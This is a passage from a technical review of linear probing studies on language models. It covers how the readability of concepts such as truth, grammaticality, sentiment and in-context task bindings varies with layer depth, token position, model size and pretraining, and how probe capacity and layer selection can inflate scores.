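| StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need several facts) | 51.9 | 61.7 | 65.8 | 73.3 | 67.5 | 60.4 |
| Coinflip (is the coin still heads up?) | 69.0 | 60.5 | 76.5 | 88.0 | 78.5 | 57.0 |

Cities and the two sets of film reviews are already close to their best scores at a quarter of the depth and then change little. Scores on the two reasoning tasks peak at two thirds of the depth and then fall. In the 40-layer LLaMA-13B, the score on the coin task is 53.0 percent at a quarter of the depth, rises to 82.5 percent at half, and falls to 64.5 percent at the last layer.

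A plausible reason for the late onset is that each layer can only combine what earlier layers have computed. To tell whether a coin is still heads up after four people have or haven't flipped it, the model has to find each person's action, combine the actions and bring the result to the token that the probe reads. Sentiment needs less combining because single words such as "worst" reveal most of it.

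The fall after the peak is harder to explain. Lad and colleagues suggest that late layers drop features that no longer help the prediction. This could explain the fall on StrategyQA, where the prompts end with "Let us think step by step", so the next token starts an explanation and predicting it does not yet require the answer. But the coin prompts require an immediate yes or no, and accuracy there falls even further, from 88 to 57 percent. With only 500 coin questions, differences of a few points mean little, but this drop is too big to be noise.

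The link between difficulty and depth is less certain than the table suggests, partly because the difficulty ratings are circular. Jin and colleagues called a dataset easy if probes did well on it in the early or middle layers, so easy datasets are readable early by definition. As an independent check, they asked three chat models the questions directly, and they report that the models' average accuracy, which ranged from 59 percent on the coin task to 94 percent on IMDb, correlated with the probe results.

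CommonClaim becomes readable gradually when measured by AUROC, which unequal classes do not inflate. AUROC rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.75 at half depth and stayed there. Jin and colleagues nevertheless list CommonClaim as a task that models understand in shallow layers, even though it was the second-hardest, with the chat models getting only 65 percent right. Their evidence is a flat accuracy curve that starts at 73.7 percent, but this reflects the class sizes, since a probe that always picks the larger class would score about the same. The F1 score, which is close to zero when a classifier hardly ever finds the smaller class, was 0.053 at the first layer.

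### The token that the probe reads

The best layer also depends on how the researcher turns a text into one vector. Batra and colleagues compared averaging the vectors of all tokens with using only the vector of the CLS token, which models such as BERT place at the start of a text and researchers often use to represent the whole. The best layer was in the early part of the model in 61.1 percent of runs with averaging, and in the late part in 66.8 percent of runs with the CLS token.

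Suppose that one word in a twenty-token sentence carries the concept, and that its mean score along the right direction differs by 4 between the two classes, with a standard deviation of 1. The other tokens carry only independent noise of the same size. At an early layer, a probe on the last token performs at chance, because attention has not yet moved the information there. A probe on the average of all the tokens does better, but averaging divides the gap between the classes by 20, to 0.2, and the standard deviation by only √20, to about 0.22. The gap is then 0.9 standard deviations, so the best threshold classifies about 67 percent of sentences correctly.

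If later layers copy the full signal to the last token, a probe there gets about 98 percent right. A probe on the average over all the tokens does better than the last-token probe in early layers but worse in later ones. If ten of the twenty words carried the signal, as the adjectives in a long film review might, the probe on the average would be almost perfect from the earliest layers.

Researchers have found this pattern in studies of real text. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) compared the two readings for recognising rhetorical questions. Averaging made the signal available at earlier layers. The last token needed deeper layers but generally scored higher there, with an AUROC of about 0.8. The paper suggests that the average does worse at those depths because it includes many tokens that carry little information about whether a question is rhetorical. The sentiment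 probes of Di Palma and colleagues showed the same shift to earlier layers when they used all the tokens.

A direction that works at one position may also fail at another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) estimated directions at the last token of each text and used them to score every token. Taking each text's highest score gave worse results than taking the last token's score, because the average activations and the spread within each class can differ between positions. A probe's score therefore describes a concept at a particular layer and token, not the layer as a whole.

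Batra and colleagues got their figures mostly from models that read the whole text at once and have fewer than 600 million parameters. They tested their four GPT-style models only on multiple-choice questions, where the best layer was on average 1.6 points better than the last layer. For text-generating models, the evidence that averaging moves the peak comes from smaller studies like the two above.

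### Further training, model type and kind of probe

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, does not move the peak for properties of words, even though it changes what the model has to produce. *Model Internal Sleuthing* included six base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and the curves for lemma and inflection had the same shape in both. Kim and Lee's models include a similar pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version trained further on mathematics. On Chinese sentences, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 94.3 percent across its layers and Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 80.8, but both curves jumped at the first layer and had no middle peak.

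In the vision model that Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned, by contrast, the best layers moved to the end after training on the probe's own task. These results are consistent if further training moves the peak only for concepts it trains the model to output. Instruction tuning would then be more likely to move the peak for refusal than for a word's tense. Assistant models also usually wrap the user's text in a template that adds tokens after it, so the last token of the prompt is no longer the last token of the text, and probes at the two positions can give different curves across layers.

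The best depth also depends on the training goal. Batra and colleagues tested models trained to give similar sentences similar vectors. When they used the vector of the CLS token or the last token, these models' final layer was usually best, because training had acted directly on that vector. Jin and colleagues found that, among text-generating models of the same family, larger ones usually reached their plateau at a smaller relative depth. The same relative depth can therefore come after a concept's onset in a large model but before it in a small one.

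Nonlinear probes can find information that linear ones miss, and this matters most in the late layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* also trained a small neural network on each layer. The network matched the linear probe on inflection, but the paper gives conflicting results for lemmas. One part reports that the network was more accurate and that its accuracy fell less with depth, while another reports that the linear probe was ahead by 0.2 to 0.5. In both, the network did better relative to the linear probe in deeper layers, which suggests that some of the drop in lemma accuracy comes from information changing form rather than disappearing. The network may have scored lower in some comparisons because it had only 64 hidden units to tell thousands of lemmas apart.

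When identifying the language of a text, the neural network and linear probes differed by less than one point on average, so the type of probe hardly matters for that task. Jin and colleagues tried only linear probes, so it is unclear whether the humps for their reasoning tasks show the layers where the model represents the answer or only those where the answer lies along a single direction.

### The middle layer as a default

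Defenders of the middle layers can accept most of this evidence. If many curves rise early and then stay level, the exact position of the peak is mostly noise, and a middle layer is a safe choice even when it is not the best. The scores from Jin and colleagues allow a rough test. In LLaMA-13B, the layer at half depth scored within 0.1 points of the best of the six depths on hate speech, both reasoning tasks, both sets of film reviews and all three sets of factual statements. In Gemma-7B, it was within one point of the best on six of the nine tasks, but trailed the best by 3.6 points on hate speech, 7.5 on StrategyQA and 11.5 on the coin task.

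The default therefore works for the meaning of single sentences, such as sentiment, sarcasm or the truth of a simple statement. It also works for a text's language and for inflection, which can be read from nearly any layer, and for factual self-awareness in Gemma 2 2B, where readability levels off long before the middle layer.

A default of half depth fails for a word's identity, which is easiest to read in the first few layers and can be mostly gone by the last. For remaining output length, readability is still rising at half depth, so a layer at about two thirds would be safer. Multi-step reasoning has the narrowest peaks, and their position varies by model, from half depth in LLaMA-13B to two thirds in Gemma-7B. Moving the default to two thirds would suit Gemma-7B but lower LLaMA-13B's score by 4.7 points on StrategyQA and 3.0 on the coin task.

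Using a fixed layer is a bigger problem when researchers compare concepts, for example when they use accessibility to estimate which concepts are salient. At the last layer of Gemma-7B, the coin task has the lowest accuracy of the nine tasks. It ranks seventh at half depth and fifth at two thirds depth, where it is ahead of hate speech and all the factual statements except those about cities. If salience determines how well a student learns from weak labels, the choice of layer would change which tasks a researcher expects the student to learn easily.

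## The case that accessibility grows with model size and pretraining

Researchers often find that probes work better on larger finished models than on smaller ones, and on later pretraining checkpoints of a model than on earlier ones.

### Grammaticality in 25 models

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, compared 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. The models belong to five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, Qwen3 and OLMo, a series from the Allen Institute for AI that publishes its checkpoints and training data. Li and Kim wanted to know whether a probe can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and they trained and tested it on different collections of sentences:

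1. They drew 1,600 sentences at random from LI-Adger, a collection of about 4,000 labeled examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook.
2. They recorded the final layer's activation at the punctuation mark that ends each sentence and computed the mass-mean direction.
3. They tested the probe on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 datasets. Each dataset covers one kind of grammatical contrast, with pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump".
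4. They repeated this 100 times with new training sentences, and did the same with shuffled labels.

A probe succeeds on a dataset if it is significantly more accurate than the probes with shuffled labels and beats them by at least 5 points on average. The probe succeeded on 9 of the 67 datasets (13.4 percent) in the smallest model, Pythia-14M, and on 63 (94.0 percent) in the largest, Qwen3-14B.

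In a second experiment, Li and Kim trained each probe on one BLiMP dataset and tested it on 40, including new sentences from the same dataset. Probes succeeded on between 7.8 percent (Pythia-14M) and 94.4 percent (Llama-3.1-8B) of the combinations of training and test dataset. Model size explained 59.0 percent of the variance in this rate across models (a correlation of about 0.77), and 51.5 percent when Li and Kim used the activation at the word that makes the sentence ungrammatical.

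A probe can count as successful without being very accurate. In the five models with the strongest signal, English probes averaged 66.6 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent. The trend therefore shows that more kinds of grammatical error become detectable in larger models, but does not show that they become easy to read.

The rise is steepest among the smallest models. In the first experiment, every model except Pythia-14M succeeded on at least 27 datasets. Pythia-70M, which has five times as many parameters as Pythia-14M, succeeded on at least 18 more datasets, at least a third of the difference between Pythia-14M and Qwen3-14B. The further 200-fold increase from Pythia-70M to Qwen3-14B adds at most 36.

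Li and Kim tested whether larger models give better probes only because they know more grammar. For pairs of sentences, they compared how often the probe scored the grammatical one higher with how often the model gave it the higher probability. The probe did worse than the model's probabilities in small models, by up to 13.4 points, but better in large ones, by up to 6.9 points. The difference had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so probe accuracy improved faster with size than the accuracy of the models' probabilities.

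Another test checked whether the probes detect grammar or just how probable a sentence is. Probes were trained on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would learn the wrong rule. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Nearly all the probes that had succeeded before still succeeded, except in the smallest models, where the direction for grammar seems to be less separate from other properties of the sentence.

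Li and Kim probed only the final layer, which may understate the growth with size, as the results of Odonnat and colleagues suggest.

### Truth in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark had made a similar claim about truth three years earlier. They concluded that language models represent the truth of factual statements linearly "at sufficient scale", based on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether a model has one direction for truth that works across topics and sentence forms, so they wrote several sets of simple statements:

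- The *cities* set has statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", and a second set negates them with "not".
- The *translation* set has statements such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", also with a negated version.
- Two *comparison* sets use the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", with number words from fifty-one to ninety-nine.
- Two *compound* sets join two statements about cities with "and" or "or".

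They added three harder sets from other researchers, covering companies, common claims and lesser-known facts. As a control, they used 10,000 texts that are not factual statements, each ending in either the most probable or the hundredth most probable next token.

Marks and Tegmark then trained probes on one or two of these sets and tested them on the others. Average accuracy was higher for larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on the number comparisons labeled more than 95 percent of the translations correctly, whichever probing method they used. Storing more facts would not by itself make a probe for number comparisons work on Spanish vocabulary, so the two kinds of statement must share a direction.

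Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations along their first two principal components, the two directions along which the data vary most. In the 7B model, the number comparisons formed clusters based on surface features, such as whether the sentence contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false sentences separated in both comparison sets, but in opposite directions. In the 70B model, they separated in the same direction for both sets.

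Suppose a model has a feature for whether the first number in a comparison is the bigger one. This feature is high for true sentences with "larger" and false sentences with "smaller", so a probe trained on the "larger" sentences would get almost all of the "smaller" sentences wrong. A feature for truth itself would separate true from false sentences in the same direction in both sets. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent surface features, medium-sized ones represent ideas such as "closely associated", and large ones represent more abstract concepts such as truth.

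A similar change with depth occurred in the 13B model. In early layers, the statements about cities and their negations separated along opposite directions. The two directions then turned until they were at right angles, and in later layers they lined up.

Probable text is often true, so a probe for probability could look like a probe for truth. The negated sets help rule this out. For statements about cities, truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability that the 70B model gives to the text. For their negations, the correlation is −0.63, because a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. Probes trained on the control texts scored below chance on sets where truth and probability are negatively correlated, while probes trained on true and false statements generalised much better.

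Marks and Tegmark also tested whether size changes how the direction affects the model's answers. They ran the intervention described earlier, with scores from 0 for no effect to 1 for the full effect, on false statements from the translation set in the two larger models:

| Training sentences | Logistic regression, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Mass-mean, 13B | Mass-mean, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
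| Cities | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| "Larger" comparisons | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" comparisons | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Control texts (probable or improbable) | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The logistic-regression directions have a much larger effect in the 70B model than in the 13B model. The mass-mean directions, except the one from the probe trained on both kinds of comparison, have about the same effect in the 70B model or a smaller one. So the 13B model already had a direction that it uses for its verdicts, but an ordinary probe was more likely to find such a direction in the larger model.

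The last row makes the interventions harder to interpret. The control texts contain no true or false statements, yet their mass-mean direction changes the verdicts almost as much as the truth directions do. This is probably because the test used translations, for which truth and probability correlate at 0.95. The effect of model size on the interventions may also be larger than the table shows, because the 70B model does not gather information at the full stop for translations as it does for cities. The evidence from transfer between datasets is stronger, but it comes from three sizes of one model family and from simple, uncontroversial statements, which can't be used to distinguish truth from common belief.

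### Probing a model as it trains

Comparing checkpoints of one model removes most of the other differences between models. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, probed 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project. They chose five properties related to trustworthiness:

- whether an answer to a question is truthful;
- whether a statement about a minority group is toxic;
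- whether a text respects privacy;
- whether a sentence expresses a stereotype;
- whether someone has randomly changed the case of 5 percent of a sentence's letters.

For each property, a separate linear probe was trained on the last token's activation at each of the 32 layers of every checkpoint, for a total of 11,520 probes per property. Accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated without a clear trend. Probes at layers 12 and 18 were generally more accurate than probes near the first or last layer.

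A truthfulness direction from halfway through pretraining could also steer the finished model. Qian and colleagues took the mass-mean direction from checkpoint 179 and added it to the activations of AmberChat, LLM360's chat version of the model. The share of truthful answers, as judged by a second model, rose from 39 to 73 percent. The direction from AmberChat itself raised it to 70 percent, so by this measure the second half of pretraining added little. Across checkpoints, steering helped more when probe accuracy was higher.

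Qian and colleagues estimated the mutual information between a layer's activations and the labels, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It rose throughout pretraining, even after probe accuracy levelled off. The layer's mutual information with the input rose briefly and then fell. They describe this as a short phase of fitting followed by a long phase of compression. If they are right, the concept may still become clearer within the activations after the probe's accuracy stops improving.

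*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* examined this period more closely, on OLMo-2 1B. The paper covers 37 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 training steps up to step 36,000, by which point the model had read about 76 billion tokens. It used four sets of sentence pairs, with a probe at each of the 16 layers on activations averaged over the tokens. The table gives the first step at which the average accuracy over all layers reached 0.70, and compares the results with a classifier that sees only the words:

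| Concept | Example of a pair | Words only | First step at 0.70 | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "She betrayed / greeted the woman" | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | "excellent / terrible food" | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Moral meaning in context | lying to "protect / humiliate" a brother | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Syntax | "handed the finished / finished the report" | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

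The probes for moral words and sentiment became highly accurate within about 1,000 steps, while the other two improved more gradually. Probes became accurate earlier for concepts whose pairs are easier to separate by words alone. At step 1,000, the moral-word probes were still less accurate than the word classifier, so their early success mostly shows that the model had begun to tell words apart. The order of the last two concepts is uncertain, because the probe for moral meaning first reached 0.70 at step 4,000 in two runs and at step 7,000 in the other two.

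A harder test gives better evidence that the model had learned more than vocabulary. The pairs about moral meaning come in four types, such as those where the motive changes and those where the person affected changes. The paper reports the accuracy of a probe trained on three types and tested on the fourth, which shares almost no key words with them. Accuracy was 0.55 at the start, 0.67 by step 2,000 and about 0.82 by step 9,000, and then stayed level. On the finished model, trained on about 2.2 trillion tokens, the probe reached 0.85, compared with 0.60 for the word classifier. Nearly all the gain came in the first 1 percent of pretraining.

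Accuracy can't rise above 1, so a flat curve could hide further improvement. The paper also measured how much random noise in the activations a probe could tolerate before its accuracy fell below 0.6. If the two classes kept moving apart during training, a probe should tolerate more noise. For moral words, the tolerated noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, but most of this change came from the scale of the activations. After the paper corrected for scale, tolerance was similar at the two steps, at 13.8 and 15.0. In this model, then, the flat accuracy curve doesn't seem to hide a large improvement. Qian and colleagues' estimate of mutual information suggests the opposite, but it uses a different model and measure.

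### A skill that small models did not acquire

The readability of simple concepts seems to level off early, but some concepts take much longer to become readable or never do in a small model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) studies information that exists only in the prompt. Each prompt lists several pairs in the form "name: task", continues with unrelated tokens, and ends with "The task for [name] is:". The names and tasks change at random every time, so a model can't have memorised the answer. With six pairs, guessing at random among the listed tasks is right 16.7 percent of the time.

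Ravulapalli and Chadha trained logistic-regression probes on a fixed middle layer at the prompt's last token. They did this at a series of checkpoints for five Pythia models. They excluded Pythia-2.8B because its published checkpoints include duplicates. The table gives the rank correlation between training step and probe accuracy, which is 1 if accuracy rises at every checkpoint:

| Model | Checkpoints | Correlation with training step | Accuracy at the end of pretraining |
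|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 9 | −0.24 | near chance |
| Pythia-410M | 10 | +0.47 (not significant) | near chance |
| Pythia-1B | 14 | +0.89 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 7 | +1.00 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 7 | +0.96 | 0.65 to 0.71 |

Concepts are much easier to read from models with 1 billion parameters than from models with 410 million, but a further increase to 6.9 billion changes little. Probes also improve reliably with pretraining only in models with at least 1 billion parameters, even though the two smaller models were trained on as much text.

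A second implementation, which used new code and chose the layer on separate data, found a similar pattern but very different accuracy levels. Probe accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.97 in Pythia-1.4B and again showed no significant trend in Pythia-410M. The rise in the larger model and the lack of a significant trend in the smaller one are therefore more reliable than any particular score.

The choice of layer matters here too. In Pythia-1.4B, a probe on the final layer had an accuracy of about 0.38, roughly 2.3 times that of guessing among the listed tasks. A probe on the best layer was 0.32 more accurate (about 0.70), and this difference grew at every checkpoint. Probing only the final layer would therefore have missed much of what pretraining added.

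Ravulapalli and Chadha also tried to correct the model's wrong answers by adding a direction that points from the model's answer towards another task. With the correct task as the target, this fixed 3 percent of wrong answers at step 1,000 in Pythia-1.4B, 80 percent at step 8,000 and 89 percent at the end. When the probe chose the target, the figures were 1, 19 and 64 percent. The model was therefore already sensitive to such a direction by step 8,000, although the probe could not yet use it well. They caution that they cannot tell from their records how much of the later gain came from better targets and how much from a change in the model's sensitivity.

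Ravulapalli and Chadha's results for the OLMo-2 models do not show the growth with size seen in Pythia. At the last checkpoint, probe accuracy was 2.3 times the guessing rate in the 1B model, 1.2 times in the 7B model and 1.6 times in the 13B model. The 7B series has only six checkpoints and stops after 34 billion tokens, so its low score may reflect too little training. The code that produced the OLMo probes is missing from the published materials, so nobody outside the project can check how the layers were chosen. Ravulapalli and Chadha treat the OLMo results as descriptive, and the results are too weak to confirm or refute the Pythia pattern.

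### Why accessibility might grow

One possible reason is that larger models have activation vectors with more dimensions, 5,120 in Pythia-12B compared with 128 in Pythia-14M. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Marks and Tegmark cite, models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.09 for 128 dimensions and 0.014 for 5,120. With less overlap, other features add less noise to a probe's score.

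The explanation fits some of the evidence. A mass-mean probe without the covariance correction can't adjust for overlapping features, so it should benefit most from extra room. It generalised worse than the other methods in LLaMA-2-7B but about as well in the larger models. The Pythia results also suggest that width matters more than depth for the in-context task. Pythia-410M has 24 layers and vectors with 1,024 entries, while Pythia-1B has 16 layers and vectors twice as wide.

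Wider vectors can't fully explain why concepts are easier to read from larger models. Vectors have 4,096 entries in LLaMA-2-7B and 5,120 in LLaMA-2-13B, which lowers the typical overlap between random directions only from 0.016 to 0.014. This drop seems too small to explain why a probe for truth transfers so much better in the 13B model. Probes also improve during pretraining, when the vector width doesn't change.

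A different explanation is that larger models learn more abstract features. Marks and Tegmark interpret the number comparisons this way, and the grammar results are consistent with it. Li and Kim found that probes were generally more accurate on the kind of grammatical error they were trained on than on other kinds, and that this advantage was largest in small and medium-sized models. In larger models, one direction covered more of English grammar. On this view, size should matter most when researchers test a probe on a different kind of example from those it was trained on. If the training and test sentences follow one template, a surface feature may be enough, and a small model can score as well as a large one.

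The shift toward more abstract features doesn't explain why a model would develop them. Nobody labels pretraining text as true, false or grammatical. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a model learns to separate true from false statements because this helps it predict the next token. In their account, true statements tend to occur together in a text, as do false ones, so detecting one false statement helps the model predict that more will follow.

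Suppose that half of all texts come from a reliable writer who always names the right country for a city, and the other half from a writer who picks one of ten countries at random. A model that ignores whether earlier statements were true should give the right country a probability of 0.55 each time. A model that recognises the first statement as true can be 91 percent sure that the writer is reliable, which raises the probability of the right country in the next statement to 0.92. If the first statement is false, the writer must be the unreliable one, and the probability falls to 0.10. Averaged over both cases, this lowers the model's loss on the second country from about 1.68 to 1.29. (The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.)

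The model can only do this if it already knows which country each city is in. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data of this kind. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps, then took much longer to learn to separate true from false statements linearly, and its loss fell as it did so. They also report experiments with pretrained language models that support the pattern.

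This account could explain growth with both kinds of scale. More pretraining gives a model time to get past memorisation, and a larger model can store more of the facts it needs to recognise an error. The account also explains why growth would stop, since refining a distinction the model already uses well would do little to improve its predictions. It predicts that scale should do little for concepts that don't help to predict text. So far the evidence for the mechanism comes mostly from an artificial setting and one concept. Li and Kim note that it is unclear whether ungrammatical sentences cluster in training data as false ones might. Researchers can check this because the data behind Pythia and OLMo are public. Li and Kim also suggest that models may learn about grammaticality more directly, from linguistics papers and language lessons in their training text.

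### A slope, a threshold or a plateau

If accessibility grew smoothly with model size, each tenfold increase in parameters would add about the same amount, such as the reported gain of roughly 5 percent in AUROC. The grammar results look a little like this from 70 million parameters upwards. But they count how many datasets pass a fixed threshold, and that count can rise smoothly even if each dataset passes suddenly. For example, if ten concepts became readable at ten different sizes, each within a narrow range, the average over all ten would still rise gradually.

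In Pythia, performance on the in-context task jumps between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, then plateaus. For truth, the change between 7 and 13 billion parameters in LLaMA-2 could also be a jump, but three model sizes are too few to distinguish a jump from a gradual rise. During pretraining, probes for single words improve sharply and plateau early. Probes for concepts that depend on several words improve later and more slowly, and performance on the in-context task in Pythia-1.4B was still improving at the last checkpoint, after 143,000 training steps.

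These results fit a curve that is flat at first, rises, and then levels off, with the rise starting at a point that depends on how hard the concept is. The effect of scale on a probe depends on where the model is on this curve. For sentiment, a model with 1 billion parameters may already be on the plateau early in pretraining, and further scale adds little. For in-context bindings, a model with 410 million parameters never leaves the flat part. A single number for growth per tenfold increase is therefore hard to apply to a new concept. The plateau may also come from the limits of the probe rather than the model. Probes for syntax and for moral meaning in context both levelled off at 0.77 in OLMo-2 1B, and *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* notes that this could be the limit of what a linear probe can get from activations averaged over a sentence. Running the same probes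 on larger models would help to show whether it is.

### Size, data and age

Comparisons across model families mix size with other differences. In Li and Kim's set of 25, every model with fewer than 500 million parameters is either a GPT-2 model from 2019 or a Pythia model from 2023. The Llama 3 and Qwen3 models are newer and start at 0.6 billion parameters. Newer models also tend to be trained on much more text. OLMo-2 1B was trained on about 2.2 trillion tokens, while every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion. A correlation across models from the smallest Pythia to Qwen3-14B therefore reflects more and probably better training data as well as size.

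Li and Kim found the strongest signal, judged by success rate and accuracy together, in five models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-7B and OLMo-2-7B. The larger Pythia-12B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen3-14B are not in this group. Either accessibility levels off at a few billion parameters, or differences in training matter more than size above that point. Tamoyan and colleagues' probes for factual self-awareness also did better on Gemma 2 2B than on the much larger Pythia 12B.

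Even among models of similar size, training data can also affect which inputs a probe's direction works on. Li and Kim trained probes on English sentences and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese. These probes succeeded almost as often as probes trained on the test language in Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, but much less often in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Li and Kim link the Llama result to its multilingual training data.

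Training after pretraining can have a large effect too. Ravulapalli and Chadha probed OLMo-2-7B before and after instruction tuning. Probe accuracy on the in-context task rose from 0.79 to 0.95 at the first stage of tuning and stayed level through the later stages. This gain of 0.16, with no change in model size, is more than twice the range of scores among the Pythia models between 1 and 6.9 billion parameters.

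The Pythia and LLaMA-2 families offer cleaner tests of size. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text in the same order, and the LLaMA-2 models share a developer and a release date. Both families provide evidence that accessibility grows with size, but in the Pythia models the growth on the in-context task ends at about 1 billion parameters. The checkpoint studies isolate the effect of pretraining even better because they follow one model at a time. However, they used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, apart from the OLMo-2 13B series, for which the probe code is missing. The part of the trend that appears only across families could come from size, data or better training methods.

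## How much of the scale trend comes from the measurement

Sceptics argue that probe scores could rise with model size even if the concept were no easier to read. A larger model has longer activation vectors, which give the probe more weights to fit. It also has more layers, so a researcher who reports the best layer is more likely to get a high score by chance.

### More dimensions for the probe

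A linear classifier with enough weights can fit any labels. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many are enough, by counting the ways of labelling a set of points that a linear classifier can get entirely right. Take N points whose vectors have d entries, and assume that the points do not line up in some special way. The classifier can then fit random labels perfectly with probability

P(N, d) = (1 / 2^(N−1)) · Σ C(N−1, k), summed over k from 0 to d

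where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N−1. This is also the chance of getting at most d heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin.

Li and Kim trained each of their grammar probes on 1,600 sentences. If the labels were random, the probability that a linear probe could separate the two classes perfectly would equal the probability that 1,599 fair coin tosses give no more heads than the vectors have entries. The tosses give about 800 heads, with a standard deviation of 20, so perfect separation is almost impossible in Pythia-70M, whose vectors have 512 entries. The probability is about 6 percent in Pythia-160M (768 entries) and practically 100 percent in Pythia-410M (1,024 entries). In Pythia-12B (5,120 entries), a probe can always separate the classes.

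When a model is wide, a probe's perfect accuracy on its training sentences is therefore no evidence that the model represents anything. Accuracy on new sentences can be evidence, because random labels don't raise it. If the labels are random, a new sentence's label is unrelated to the direction the probe found, so the probe is right half the time at any width.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) describes an extreme case, a probe trained to predict whether Llama 3.3 70B would answer a request or ask a clarifying question. The probe had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, so it would have fitted the training data even without a real signal. Jalal-Kamali scored it only on examples it had not trained on, and repeated the whole procedure 200 times at each layer with shuffled labels. From layer 16 onwards, the real score was higher than all 200 shuffled ones.

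Wider vectors can raise a probe's accuracy on new examples when these share something accidental with the training examples. Suppose that 2,000 words each have an arbitrary label and the same vector in every sentence, and that the test sentences reuse the training words. A probe on vectors with 2,048 entries can store all the labels and get every test sentence right, while a probe on vectors with 512 entries can't store them all and scores lower. Accuracy would rise with model size although the labels reflect no concept. Splitting the data by word instead of by sentence prevents this.

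Hewitt and Liang found that probes with the usual settings had far more capacity than they needed, and that restricting them heavily, for example to 10 hidden dimensions, reduced accuracy only slightly.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that probes on larger models needed fewer labels. They trained probes on the Qwen2.5 models to tell whether short factual statements were true, using between 32 and a million labels. The probe on the 0.5-billion-parameter model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best score, and the probe on the 72-billion-parameter model needed about 240. If the probes' extra weights were the main reason for better scores on larger models, those probes should have needed more labels, because they have more weights to estimate.

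### More layers to choose from

Probing every layer and reporting the highest score overstates accuracy on average. Suppose the true accuracy is 0.8 at every layer and 400 test examples give each score a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the best score from 12 layers is on average 1.63 standard errors, or 0.033, above the true accuracy. The best score from 80 layers is on average 2.43 standard errors, or 0.049, above it. The 80-layer model then seems 0.016 more accurate than the 12-layer model, although the two are equally accurate.

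The bias is small next to the trends in question. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, while Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and over 400 times as many parameters. Over that range, the bias adds about 0.006 for each tenfold increase in size. The bias should be even smaller for real layers, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and produce many of the same errors on the test examples.

In their study of 16 models, Acharya and colleagues measured this bias by comparing the best layer's score with the score of a layer chosen on other data. The difference ranged from 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task, and did not tend to be larger in deeper models.

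Acharya and colleagues probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, so deeper models had no more candidate layers, and this measurement does not fully test the calculation above. But in an earlier run they probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more candidates, and each task's average accuracy differed from the later run's by at most 0.021. Their method may also understate the bias a little, because they chose the layer using probes trained partly on the examples used for the final score.

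### The letters of a word

Acharya and colleagues designed their study to find out whether larger models store more about a word's spelling or only make better use of it when a prompt asks. They used English words of three to nine letters and eleven tasks, such as naming a word's last letter or its most frequent letter. Each word appeared in a question (*The last letter of the word "cat" is*) and in a neutral sentence (*The word "cat" appears in this sentence.*). They probed two places:

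- The word's own tokens in the neutral sentence. These come before any question, so a probe there can only read what the model represents about the word regardless of the task.
- The last token of each prompt. In the question, this is where the model has to produce its answer.

No word appeared in both the training and the test data. The nuisance floor was the score of the best classifier that saw only simple properties of the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. This floor is far above chance. For the last letter, it was 0.55, while always giving the most common answer scored about 0.15.

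The word's own tokens carried information about its first, last and most frequent letters above the floor in all 16 models. For the last and most frequent letters, 69 to 82 percent of this information was already in the token embedding, before the first layer. The amount of information did not grow reliably with model size. Its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.47 for the last letter, which was not statistically significant, −0.05 for the most frequent letter and −0.16 for the first.

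At the last token of the question, the correlation with size was 0.73 for the last letter and 0.72 for the most frequent letter. The next table shows how much the difference between the question and the neutral sentence grew for each tenfold increase in parameters, when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Property in the question | All layers | Second half of the layers | First quarter of the layers |
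|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter | +0.126 | +0.162 | −0.014 |
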